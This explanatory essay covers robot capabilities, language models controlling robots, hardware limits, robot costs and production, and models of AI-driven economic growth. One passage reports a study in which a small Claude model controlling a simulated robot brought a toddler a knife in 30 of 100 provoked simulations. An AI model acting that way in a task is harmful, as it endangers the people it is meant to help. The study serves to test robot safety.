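Before Waymo accepts paying passengers in a new city, it maps the streets in detail, adapts its software to local conditions and tests the cars with employees. It also needs depots, chargers and often new permits. In California, a company needs permission from one agency to run cars without drivers and from another to charge for rides.

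Factory robots may not need as long as robotaxis did. A dropped bracket costs almost nothing and a factory can keep people away from its robots, so it can start using a robot that fails far more often than a taxi safely could. But Waymo automated cars that already existed, and driving needs little more than steering, accelerating and braking. A robot that does housework or repairs has to control many joints and handle objects it has never seen.

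### What robots now do without constant help

**Warehouses** are furthest ahead among workplaces where robots handle objects. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, though an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimate that such systems are more than 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent. These machines were built for particular jobs, but general-purpose robots are also beginning to pack orders, with remote staff ready to take over.

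**Factories** use far more robots, but most of them follow fixed programs, though some newer ones can adapt. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and says they are 99 percent reliable and as fast as people. Most robotic assembly is much less advanced. According to Rivière and Denain, the closest thing to a robot that assembles IKEA furniture positions one type of plank while a person drives all the screws.

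**Field work** is automated mainly where the job is driving. Driverless trucks haul ore in mines, and robots inspect remote infrastructure. On building sites, specialised machines lay bricks, survey the ground or drive piles, but people do most of the work between those steps.

People still do almost all **repair** work. A fair test of the skills required is connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and the robot can't easily see what it is doing. As of February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that had attempted the whole task. In one experiment, a robot succeeded every time at plugging in four types of rigid connector, but each one took 27 seconds and the sockets were easy to reach.

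**Homes** have had robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers for years. Folding laundry and tidying up are the chores closest to being automated next, because robots have done both in unfamiliar houses. Robots from the company Weave fold customers' clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, but remote specialists still step in when a fold goes wrong.

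## Whether AI research can remove the physical limits

When one of Weave's robots folds a shirt badly, a specialist steps in, working through a screen. The specialist's job is therefore a cognitive task, even though its result is physical. An AI that could do every remote job could do this one too, and the robots would then need no human help. Binder extends this reasoning to most physical work and concludes that AGI would probably lead to the robots the economy lacks.

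### From remote work to robots

Binder starts from the claim that doing all remote work requires controlling things in real time, reasoning about space, predicting how objects will move and learning on the job. A person with these skills can usually operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months. An AI with the same skills should be able to do this too, and once one copy has learned to run a crane, its developers can transfer what it learned to other copies.

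The argument also depends on having suitable machines. People already get useful work out of teleoperated robots that are much cruder than a human body. An operator in a virtual-reality headset has used 1X's humanoid robot NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. If a person can load a dishwasher with that body, the body isn't what prevents an AI from doing it. One reader, commenting on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, similarly argued that superhuman AI should be much better than people at using any teleoperated robot.

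Such demonstrations set a lower bound on what a robot's body can do, and so far that bound is fairly modest. Binder accepts that the robots are slow and clumsy, that nobody shows them digging or using power tools, and that their reliability is hard to judge from choreographed videos.

The assumption about skills is also open to doubt. Few remote jobs involve controlling machines, so an AI could do nearly all of today's remote work, and transform offices, without being able to operate a crane. Binder agrees that such an AI is possible but doesn't expect AI to develop that way.

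### Language models at the controls

Researchers can now test part of this argument by connecting general-purpose language models to robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

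The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking the robot to a goal, which every model could do. In the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. Across all the models, the robot put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and it never put any laundry in the washing machine.

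People can do both chores by teleoperating a humanoid, though not this simulated one. The failures are therefore probably due more to the models than to the limits of robot bodies. Binder's claim is about an AI that can do all remote work, which today's models can't, so the failures don't refute it.

AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best model tested completed only 5.5 percent of simulated kitchen tasks when it steered a robot arm directly. In September, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model in the humanoid test, scored 22.5 percent on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 had scored 0.9 percent on the same benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's score put it ahead of 40 publicly listed robot models, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026).

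Real robots show a similar trend. The robotics company XDOF had Astra control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 19.6 to 41.2 percent in two months. The newer version tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

It's less clear that these gains come from general intelligence. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models and found that those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots far better than its coding scores predict, and Playground suspects that AI companies now train their models specifically for robots. 定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that OpenAI has bought about 10 million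 hours of robot-related data. If that data explains Astra's performance, better office AI won't automatically bring robot skills, though a company willing to pay can acquire them.

Speed is a more obvious weakness. Astra takes 18.6 seconds to choose an action, according to 定焦One, while a specialised robot model takes a few hundredths of a second. In one test by the robotics company Galbot, 30 seconds of simulated walking required 250 decisions averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) explains that the researchers had to pause the simulation for each decision. A real robot can't be paused in this way because gravity keeps acting on it.

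Extra time also makes simulated results look better than real ones. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the researchers let Astra study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled to 81.9 percent because it could notice mistakes and try again. The researchers found that safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time mostly rule out retrying for that long on real robots.

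Engineers can avoid some of the slowness by pairing the large model with a small, fast one, as Physical Intelligence does. Galbot's pairing succeeded at 48 percent of a selection of RoboDojo tasks. But Berman and colleagues found that a robot model did worse overall with a language model supervising it than on its own. Older language models ruined most of its work, while the best recent ones closed most of the gap and helped it with tasks it couldn't do alone.

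Good judgement in text may not carry over to controlling a robot either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood the same situation when they controlled a simulated robot. One small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

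### Whether robots need better hands

Even a perfect controller might not be enough if robots' hands are too weak and have too little sense of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks, a roboticist whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, thinks companies are wasting money by training humanoids mainly on videos of people's hands. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object begins to slip.

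Brooks argues that AI learned to handle speech, images and text only after engineers had found good ways to record and process them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs to hear. Nobody has an equivalent method for recording touch and playing it back.

Robot hands also lack strength. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, according to figures quoted by Inference Magazine, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can hold 9 kilograms and the five-fingered Shadow hand only 4. Brooks says no jointed robot fingers are yet strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robots still use two parallel jaws or suction cups.

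Binder replies that most jobs don't need a human hand. An engineer can bolt a welding torch to a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to grip it. Some industrial arms can lift 2,300 kilograms. Specialized machines already do many fiddly factory jobs, and an automatic screwdriver can detect a crooked screw from the twisting force. People also farm and weld with split-hook artificial hands, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch.

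An experiment that Brooks describes gives some support to both sides. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, but she still lit the match. Intelligence and eyesight can evidently make up for some missing touch, although the task takes longer. But the woman could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and many robots can't sense such forces.

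Some tasks needed less touch than experts thought. Benjie Holson, who devised the household challenges for humanoids, expected that robots would need a sense of force to insert a key and spread peanut butter, but he told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. Tight fits are still hard when a robot has to judge contact from camera images. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice out of 20.

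Wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and aircraft, are one of the hardest cases for Binder. Machines can cut, strip and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, because the cables have no fixed shape and nearly every design is different. Repairs that people do by feel, such as tightening a bolt behind a panel, are also hard to automate. Binder proposes redesigning the work. A machine could pull out a whole failed module and take it to a bench for repair, and engineers could build new equipment with connectors that robots can easily reach.

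This is convincing for new factories but less so for existing ones. Bolts that are awkward to work on stay in a power station until somebody replaces the equipment around them. Binder guesses that today's robots couldn't do a few percent of the tasks needed for physical production, even with AGI controlling them, and that a larger share would be possible but awkward. Binder hasn't checked the construction tasks one by one to see which of them a machine could do.

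### One round of hardware research

Robots will need better hardware if Binder is too optimistic about existing bodies. Inference Magazine describes several attempts to develop it, funded by the British research agency ARIA. One group is developing a skin that conducts more electricity the harder something presses on it. Another is making an artificial muscle that contracts when a current runs through it, but so far it needs a very high voltage. Others hope to replace gearboxes with magnets.

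AI can speed up parts of this work. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog alone and was about 20 times faster than the best human team at everything the people had completed. The people weren't robotics experts, but less than a year earlier the best Claude model couldn't connect to the robot by itself.

AI can also build simulations. 机器之心 describes a researcher who gave GPT-6 Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot. Astra rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator and estimated the objects' physical properties. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, expects roboticists to use Astra to produce many more virtual training environments. But a simulator can't reliably predict how a new rubber will crack or wear unless someone has measured similar materials.

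The next table gives invented times for one round of research on a new touch-sensitive fingertip. In the last two columns, AI is assumed to do all the cognitive work almost instantly while people do the physical work at their usual speed.

| Illustration: step | Weeks now | Weeks with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a design and model it on a computer | 8 | 0 | Almost nothing |
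| Get the materials and make the fingertip | 6 | 6 | Deliveries, moulding and curing |
| Connect it to a robot | 2 | 1 | Mounting, wiring and calibration |
| Teach the robot to use it | 3 | 2 | Recording real contacts |
| Use it until it wears out | 4 | 4 | The wear itself |
| Work out why it failed | 1 | 0 | Almost nothing |
| Total | 24 | 13 | |

AI makes this round a little less than twice as fast, however intelligent it is. If a good fingertip takes six rounds, the project shrinks from 144 weeks to 78. Better designs could also reduce the number of rounds. With three rounds, the project would take 39 weeks, a little over a quarter of the original time.

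A laboratory can save more time by testing many designs at once, since ten fingertips take no longer to wear out than one. This requires ten prototypes and more robots and technicians, so spending more can speed up research in some ways that intelligence can't. Inference Magazine expects very good AI to reduce the number of rounds of testing but not to eliminate them.

Binder and Inference Magazine disagree mainly about how much of this research has to come first. Binder thinks that companies could start with imperfect robots and improve them while building more, and that the AI operating them could report exactly what went wrong. Inference Magazine thinks that automating all physical work would require a big advance in hardware. Both could be right, because robots might do most industrial work years before they can do the last few percent.

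### Research beyond robotics

Robots are one way around a shortage of physical labor. Discoveries might also help by reducing the physical work a product needs. For example, a new coating could let a bridge go twice as long between repaints. How quickly AI can make such discoveries depends on how much experimentation they require.

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI has advanced quickly there. AI can also write better control software, plan factories and look for overlooked patterns in old data without physical experiments. But testing a bridge coating still requires someone to expose it to rain and salt, and a medical trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years.

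The ceiling formula gives a rough limit on how much unlimited thinking could speed up research. Suppose research spending is split equally between thinking and experiments, and σ between them is 0.7. If experiments stay the same, research can go at most about five times as fast. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for research itself; the 0.7 comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which takes it from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing.

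A fivefold limit on the speed of research is much less restrictive than a fivefold limit on output. Discoveries accumulate, so research at five times the current speed would do 20 years' work in four, although a single long experiment wouldn't finish any sooner. Some of that work might produce better robots, which would raise the limit on output.

Epoch AI argues that research will account for only a small part of AI's economic value. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI attributes 0.4 percentage points of that growth, about a fifth, to research and development. It attributes about half to investment in equipment and buildings, and much of the rest to sources such as better management and learning on the job. Americans also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary jobs has far more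 potential value.

This is a good reason not to expect most of AI's revenue to come from research. But the one-fifth figure probably understates how much growth depends on research, because growth accounting attributes the growth from new machines largely to investment. Broad automation also has to include physical jobs to reach its full value, and many of those jobs can't be automated without better robots.

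Epoch AI also argues that research is itself partly physical. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do, including preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six. An AI able to do a researcher's whole job could therefore do most other jobs too. However, an AI with broader skills than abstract reasoning could do some of the remaining eight tasks, such as planning a study, from a computer.

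AI can also speed up research without doing all of it. People can run the experiments while AI designs them and interprets the results. Research employs so few people that a small fraction of displaced office workers would double the laboratory staff, if they could learn the work.

Robotics may benefit from this arrangement more than most experimental fields. A wear test on a robot hand takes weeks, a failed prototype usually harms nobody, and a company can test hundreds of copies at once. Medical researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover. Better AI could therefore bring capable robots years sooner, even if much of medicine still advanced only as fast as its trials.

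## Robot numbers, costs and production growth

Even if better AI soon makes robots capable of most physical work, companies will have to build them in large numbers and sell them at a price employers will pay. Factories already use millions of robot arms, but general-purpose robots are still rare, and few do work that people would otherwise be paid to do.

### How many robots there are

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. China installed 354,000 of these and the United States almost 38,500. The International Federation of Robotics expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is a rise of about 7 percent a year, at which rate annual installations would double in about ten years.

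Many factories could use far more industrial robots. Manufacturers worldwide have 152 for every 10,000 employees, while those in South Korea have 1,066, according to IFR (2026). If all manufacturers matched South Korea's ratio, the world would have about 35 million industrial robots instead of five million. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

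Humanoid robots are much rarer than industrial robots, but their numbers are growing faster. Makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments are about the same as the third quarter's, the year's total will be roughly 55,000. That is more than three times the 16,000 that Counterpoint counted for 2025, but a twelfth of the expected number of new industrial robots.

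These counts are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 humanoids. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists a lower count of 19,100 by Smart Analytics Global, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that another Chinese industry body put the country's shipments above 40,000. The counts may differ partly because some include prototypes and robots that companies build for their own use. Every count that gives a growth rate shows that shipments have at least tripled in a year.

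### Where the humanoids go

Most humanoid robots don't yet do physical work that is in short supply. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were used for entertainment, research and producing training data. About 19 percent served or guided customers. Another 13 percent were used in manufacturing and 5 percent in warehousing, together about 4,000 robots.

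Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, attributes more than 70 percent of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The two firms probably define their categories differently, since a robot that greets shoppers could count as commercial. Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful here because it separates factories and warehouses from other uses. It also fits better with 2025 figures from IDC (2026), another market research firm, which put more than 85 percent of humanoids in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

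Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). AgiBot, the largest maker, may have nearly 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Galbot's robots have moved from a trial to routine work in pharmacies. Most humanoids in factories and warehouses are still in trials, though the research firm Counterpoint expects wider use there in the first half of 2027.

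Counterpoint Research's earlier *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72 percent of new humanoids in 2027. If total shipments doubled that year, those industries would need to take about eight times as many as factories and warehouses seem likely to take in 2026. Most of these customers are still running trials, so that would be a very sudden change.

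The entertainment business helps makers learn to build robots cheaply and in quantity. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that Unitree, the second-largest maker, made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. But a company can get very good at making robots that dance without making one that an employer would use for work.

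### Agility's accounts

The best public evidence on humanoids at work comes from Agility Robotics, an American company whose two-legged robot, Digit, moves boxes and plastic totes in warehouses and factories. Agility had to disclose its finances before it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. In 2025 it had revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of nearly $140 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). About 63.5 percent of the revenue came from related parties, leaving $650,100 from unrelated customers, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026).

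Agility now quotes a rent of about $8,500 a month, or $102,000 a year, for its next robot, Digit 5. At that price, its 2025 revenue would equal a year's rent for about 17 robots, and its revenue from unrelated customers would equal a year's rent for about six. Early customers may have paid less, so the number of working robots could be higher.

By June 2026 Agility's robots had worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites, according to Quartz (2026). That is about as many hours as 33 full-time employees work in a year. At one of the sites, a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, Agility's Digit robots had moved 100,000 totes by November 2025, about 17 months after the commercial contract began. That averages fewer than 200 a day, which 钛媒体 compares with one shift's work for one person. The comparison may understate what the robots can do, because the total doesn't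 account for how many hours they ran or how many totes there were to move.

Agility also has orders for Digit 5 worth more than $300 million over several years, but they depend on the robot meeting agreed milestones and specifications. At the quoted rent plus a $25,000 deployment fee, $300 million would pay for about 560 robots for five years. Agility's factory in Oregon can make up to 10,000 robots a year. The first customers should get Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.

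Other plans are even less firm. The farm machinery maker AGCO intends to test Digit at a Kansas plant in 2027, starting with jobs such as sorting and stacking parts, according to Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*. Infox.ru mentions a plan by Toyota to deploy 400,000 humanoids at its sites, but does not mention a contract or delivery schedule. Making that many would take about seven years at the current rate of world production.

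### What an hour of robot work costs

The cost of getting an hour's worth of human work from a robot matters more than the robot's price. To calculate it, an employer adds the yearly costs of the robot, its installation, upkeep and supervision, then divides the total by the hours the robot runs that year and by its speed relative to a person.

The rent Agility charges for its Digit robot includes software and maintenance. If Digit runs 20 hours a day all year, the rent comes to about $14 an hour, compared with the $30.50 that Agility gives as the full cost of an hour of human labour. Digit is then cheaper if it works at more than 46 percent of a person's speed. At a fifth of a person's speed, which 钛媒体 uses as an example, Digit costs about $70 to do the work a person does in an hour. In a workplace that runs one eight-hour shift, 250 days a year, the rent alone is $51 an hour, so Digit costs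 more than a person even if it works as fast as one.

The machine accounts for less than half of the rent. Agility would also sell a Digit 5 for about $200,000, or $40,000 a year over the five-year life the company assumes. The other $62,000 a year in rent covers software, maintenance and any profit. Agility's co-founder says the company aims to charge about as much as human labour costs, so competition could lower the rent even if the robot were no cheaper to build.

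Binder's example is much more favourable. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock does $30,000 worth of work in 1,000 hours, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The next table starts with this case, and its assumptions become gradually less favourable. From the second row on, the robot works eight hours a day, seven days a week, at half a person's speed. The supervisors earn $30 an hour.

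| Illustration: a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour | Saving per week | Weeks to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours a day at human speed | $5,040 | 6 |
| 8 hours a day at half speed | $840 | 36 |
| Also $25,000 for integration | $840 | 65 |
| Also $3,000 a year for upkeep | $782 | 70 |
| Also one supervisor for every 20 robots | $698 | 79 |
| One supervisor for every 5 robots instead | $446 | 123 |

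Even a payback period of 123 weeks might be acceptable if the robot lasts five years, but not if it wears out in two. With one supervisor for every two robots, the employer would lose money every week because supervision would cost more than the robots save. Reliability therefore matters at least as much as price, since it determines how many robots one person can supervise.

Binder's case also depends on the workplace having enough work to keep a robot busy around the clock. A robot that runs 168 hours a week at human speed does the work of about four full-time employees. A parcel warehouse might be able to use all of those hours, but a restaurant kitchen or a building site with close neighbours couldn't.

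The payback time also depends on wages. If labour costs $5 an hour, as it might in a poorer country, the robot in the second row takes 214 weeks to pay for itself, not counting integration, upkeep or supervision. Companies will therefore probably use robots first where wages are high, although most of the world's manual workers live elsewhere.

### Falling prices

A price of $30,000 is plausible. Makers earned about $440 million from roughly 18,000 humanoids in 2025, or about $24,000 each, according to IDC figures published by CGTN (2026). Industrial robots cost about the same. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 for each of the 542,000 robots installed in 2024.

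But the average humanoid isn't built for heavy work. Many are small models made for performances and research, while a Digit 5 costs about seven times as much as Binder's robot. At $200,000, a robot that works eight hours a day at half speed would take more than four and a half years to save as much as it cost. The average price could therefore rise for a while as factories make up more of the buyers. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts $15 billion for 446,000 humanoids in China in 2030, or about $34,000 each.

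The main scenario in *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), by the consulting firm Roland Berger, implies an average humanoid robot price of $40,000 in 2030, $30,000 in 2035 and $20,000 in 2040, a fall of about 7 percent a year. Prices could fall faster if robots follow a pattern common in manufacturing, in which costs drop by perhaps 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubles. Eight doublings, from about 75,000 humanoids to about 19 million, would then cut the price of a $30,000 robot to about $5,000.

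AI gets cheaper much faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that its price falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, a task that cost $1,000 would cost less than four cents after four years. The price of motors and metal could not plausibly fall nearly as fast.

As AI gets cheaper, the body will make up a growing share of the cost of robot work. But if AI could replace the supervisors reliably and at no cost, the payback period in the table would fall from 123 weeks to 70. Further savings would have to come from cheaper, faster or longer-lasting machines.

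### How long it would take to make 10 million a year

If makers produce 55,000 humanoids in 2026, they would reach 10 million a year in about 7.5 years if output doubled every year, and in 4.7 years if it tripled. Output has slightly more than tripled this year, but a young industry can triple its output by opening a few factories. The next table compares those rates with some forecasts and with earlier industries.

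| Rate of growth | Years for output to double | Years from 55,000 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Output triples every year | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Output doubles every year | 1 | 7.5 |
| IDC's forecast for humanoids in 2030 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| American aircraft, 1940–44 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Electric cars worldwide, 2012–22 | 1.6 | 12 |
| American cars, 1908–16 | 1.7 | 13 |
| IFR's forecast for industrial robots, 2026–29 | 10 | 75 |

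American factories built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. Output nearly doubled each year until 1943, then grew by 12 percent in 1944. The government paid for the aircraft and much of the new factory space, and car makers switched to war work. Early car makers, without such help, raised American output from about 64,000 cars in 1908 to 1.5 million in 1916, but world output of motor vehicles didn't reach 10 million a year until about 1950. Sales of electric cars grew from about 120,000 in 2012 to 10 million in 2022, partly because their makers already knew how to make cars.

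Doubling every year for seven or eight years would therefore be faster than any of these three examples. It could still be possible, because a humanoid is a much smaller product. If each one weighs 70 kilograms, 10 million of them weigh about as much as half a million cars, and the world makes around 90 million vehicles a year. Agility's factory covers 70,000 square feet. A thousand factories like it could assemble 10 million robots a year on about 6.5 square kilometres of floor, although most of the parts would come from elsewhere. Electronics companies could also convert existing plants. Foxconn, which assembles phones and computers for other companies, led a $201 million investment in Agility.

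Most forecasters expect slower growth than doubling every year. IDC expects shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, and TechNode (2026) reports a forecast of 500,000. The research firm Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Roland Berger's main scenario has one million in 2030 and 10 million in 2035, and its optimistic scenario has three times as many in both years. Nobody has much basis for such forecasts, because they depend on whether robots become good enough for ordinary employers, and not only theme parks, to want them.

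A robot that runs 20 hours a day at half a person's speed does 70 hours of human work a week, a little less than two full-time jobs. Even 10 million of these robots a year would add only about half a percent to the labour supply of a world with more than three billion workers. If they all went to the United States, they would add roughly a tenth to its workforce each year. To change physical output quickly worldwide, robot production would have to keep growing well past 10 million a year, perhaps with robots doing much of the work in the factories.

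### Parts that could run short

A humanoid needs many more moving parts than an industrial robot. Nearly every one of the Unitree G1's 29 joints needs a motor, a gearbox and sensors. Building ten million of these robots a year would take about 290 million sets of these parts. A typical industrial arm has six joints, so this year's 655,000 new industrial robots need only about four million sets.

Gears are probably harder to supply than ordinary small motors, which factories already make by the billions each year. The gearbox in a robot's joint has to be small, strong and almost free of play, because a tiny error at the shoulder becomes a large one at the hand. Making such gears takes precise machine tools, and the companies that build those tools would have to expand first.

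The rare-earth magnets in humanoids' motors could be hard to get outside China. If each humanoid used two kilograms of them, 10 million humanoids would need 20,000 tonnes, perhaps a tenth of what the world now makes in a year. That is manageable over several years, but China makes about nine tenths of these magnets and restricted their export in 2025. Chinese companies also make nearly all the humanoids, so a trade dispute might slow American makers without reducing the world total much. Agility gets about 75 percent of Digit's parts from within the United States, according to The Robot Report, but a motor assembled there can still contain a Chinese magnet.

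Each robot also needs a computer on board. Ten million processors is small compared with the more than one billion phones sold each year, but robots need more powerful chips than phones do, and robot makers would have to compete with data centres for them. A robot can run its larger models on a remote computer if the connection is fast enough and doesn't fail in the middle of a job.

Companies can also design robots that need fewer of the scarce parts. Replacing the G1's legs with wheels, for example, would eliminate 12 joints, and a simple gripper needs far fewer motors than a five-fingered hand. Galbot already sells a wheeled robot with two arms for heavy loads in factories and warehouses. It can't climb stairs, but most factory floors are flat.

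## How fast the economy could grow once robots do physical work

Factories can make machines but not the people to run them. If a country doubled its factories without finding more workers, many of the new ones would stand idle. Binder thinks this is why Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and why most of the remaining fifth only replaces worn-out equipment. If robots and AI could do all the work, factories could produce their own workforce, and a country could usefully reinvest far more of what it produces.

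### An economy with only machines and consumer goods

Suppose an economy has 100 machines and 100 workers, and each machine needs one worker. In a year, a machine can make either one new machine or one unit of consumer goods. Ten machines wear out every year, so ten make replacements and the other 90 make consumer goods. An extra machine would be useless because nobody could run it. Total output stays at 100 until the workforce grows or somebody invents a better machine.

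Now suppose every new machine comes with a robot that runs it, at no extra cost. If half the machines make more machines, they add 50 in the first year while 10 wear out, so the total grows by 40 percent. Consumer goods output drops from 90 to 50 at first, but reaches 98 in the third year and about 1,450 in the eleventh, 16 times the original level.

Once robots do physical work, the economy could grow faster even without new inventions. Trammell and Korinek's review found that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, but that automating research alone might not.

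The growth rate in this example depends on how quickly machines can copy themselves, how quickly they wear out and how much people consume. If all the machines made more machines, their number would grow by 90 percent a year, but they would produce nothing for people to consume.

### The fastest rate American industry could sustain

Binder applies this reasoning to real industries. The US government's input-output tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables record the buildings and equipment each one uses. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything:

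x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is the materials and services this production uses up, Dx is the replacement of worn-out capital, Bx is the stock of capital the industries need, and g is the growth rate. Solving the equation gives the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has a single industry. Each dollar of yearly output requires buildings and equipment worth 80 cents, uses up 50 cents of materials, and wears out 6 cents of that capital. Reinvesting the remaining 44 cents would expand the capital by 55 percent a year. Output would then double in about 15 months if new capital started work immediately.

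The first part of Binder's longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts by assuming that labour is free, then adds complications one at a time. The table converts the study's growth rates into doubling times.

| Each row adds to the one above | Years to double, plants used as now | Years to double, plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
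| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row uses a standard economic formula for how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. Binder also calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the supply of goods for people would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out construction delays, because halving the growth rate with delays included would give a doubling time of a little over two years.

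Results are similar for most other rich countries. With free labour and plants used as they are now, the doubling time averages 1.3 years across 16 rich countries, including the United States, and ranges from 1.0 to 1.8 years.

The cost of robots matters more than Binder suggests. The calculation assumes that a $30,000 robot works almost nonstop and replaces about four full-time workers, or $7,500 per worker. Agility's $200,000 Digit 5, running 20 hours a day at half a person's speed, would cost about 15 times as much per worker. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not significantly affect growth. In the longer study, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now. Growth would still be far faster than in any economy in history.

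These calculations assume that robots use the production methods of 2017. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets the methods change and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Robots don't need offices, payroll departments or trucks with cabs. Cheap equipment that wears out quickly would also make more sense in a fast-growing economy, because a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible part of a much larger economy.

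Old production methods would be useful if robot labour were cheap. A steel mill in 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery. Binder calculates that the fastest rate at which American industry could grow with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced people with expensive machines.

The saving on offices is convincing, but much of the rest is speculative. Nobody has tested how well a modern economy could combine methods from five different decades, and engineers might not be able to make durable equipment much cheaper by shortening its life.

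### Starting from today's economy

The American economy would have to shift toward machinery and construction before it could grow at these rates. Machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of output to 17.1 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Robots themselves would make up only 1.4 percent of output.

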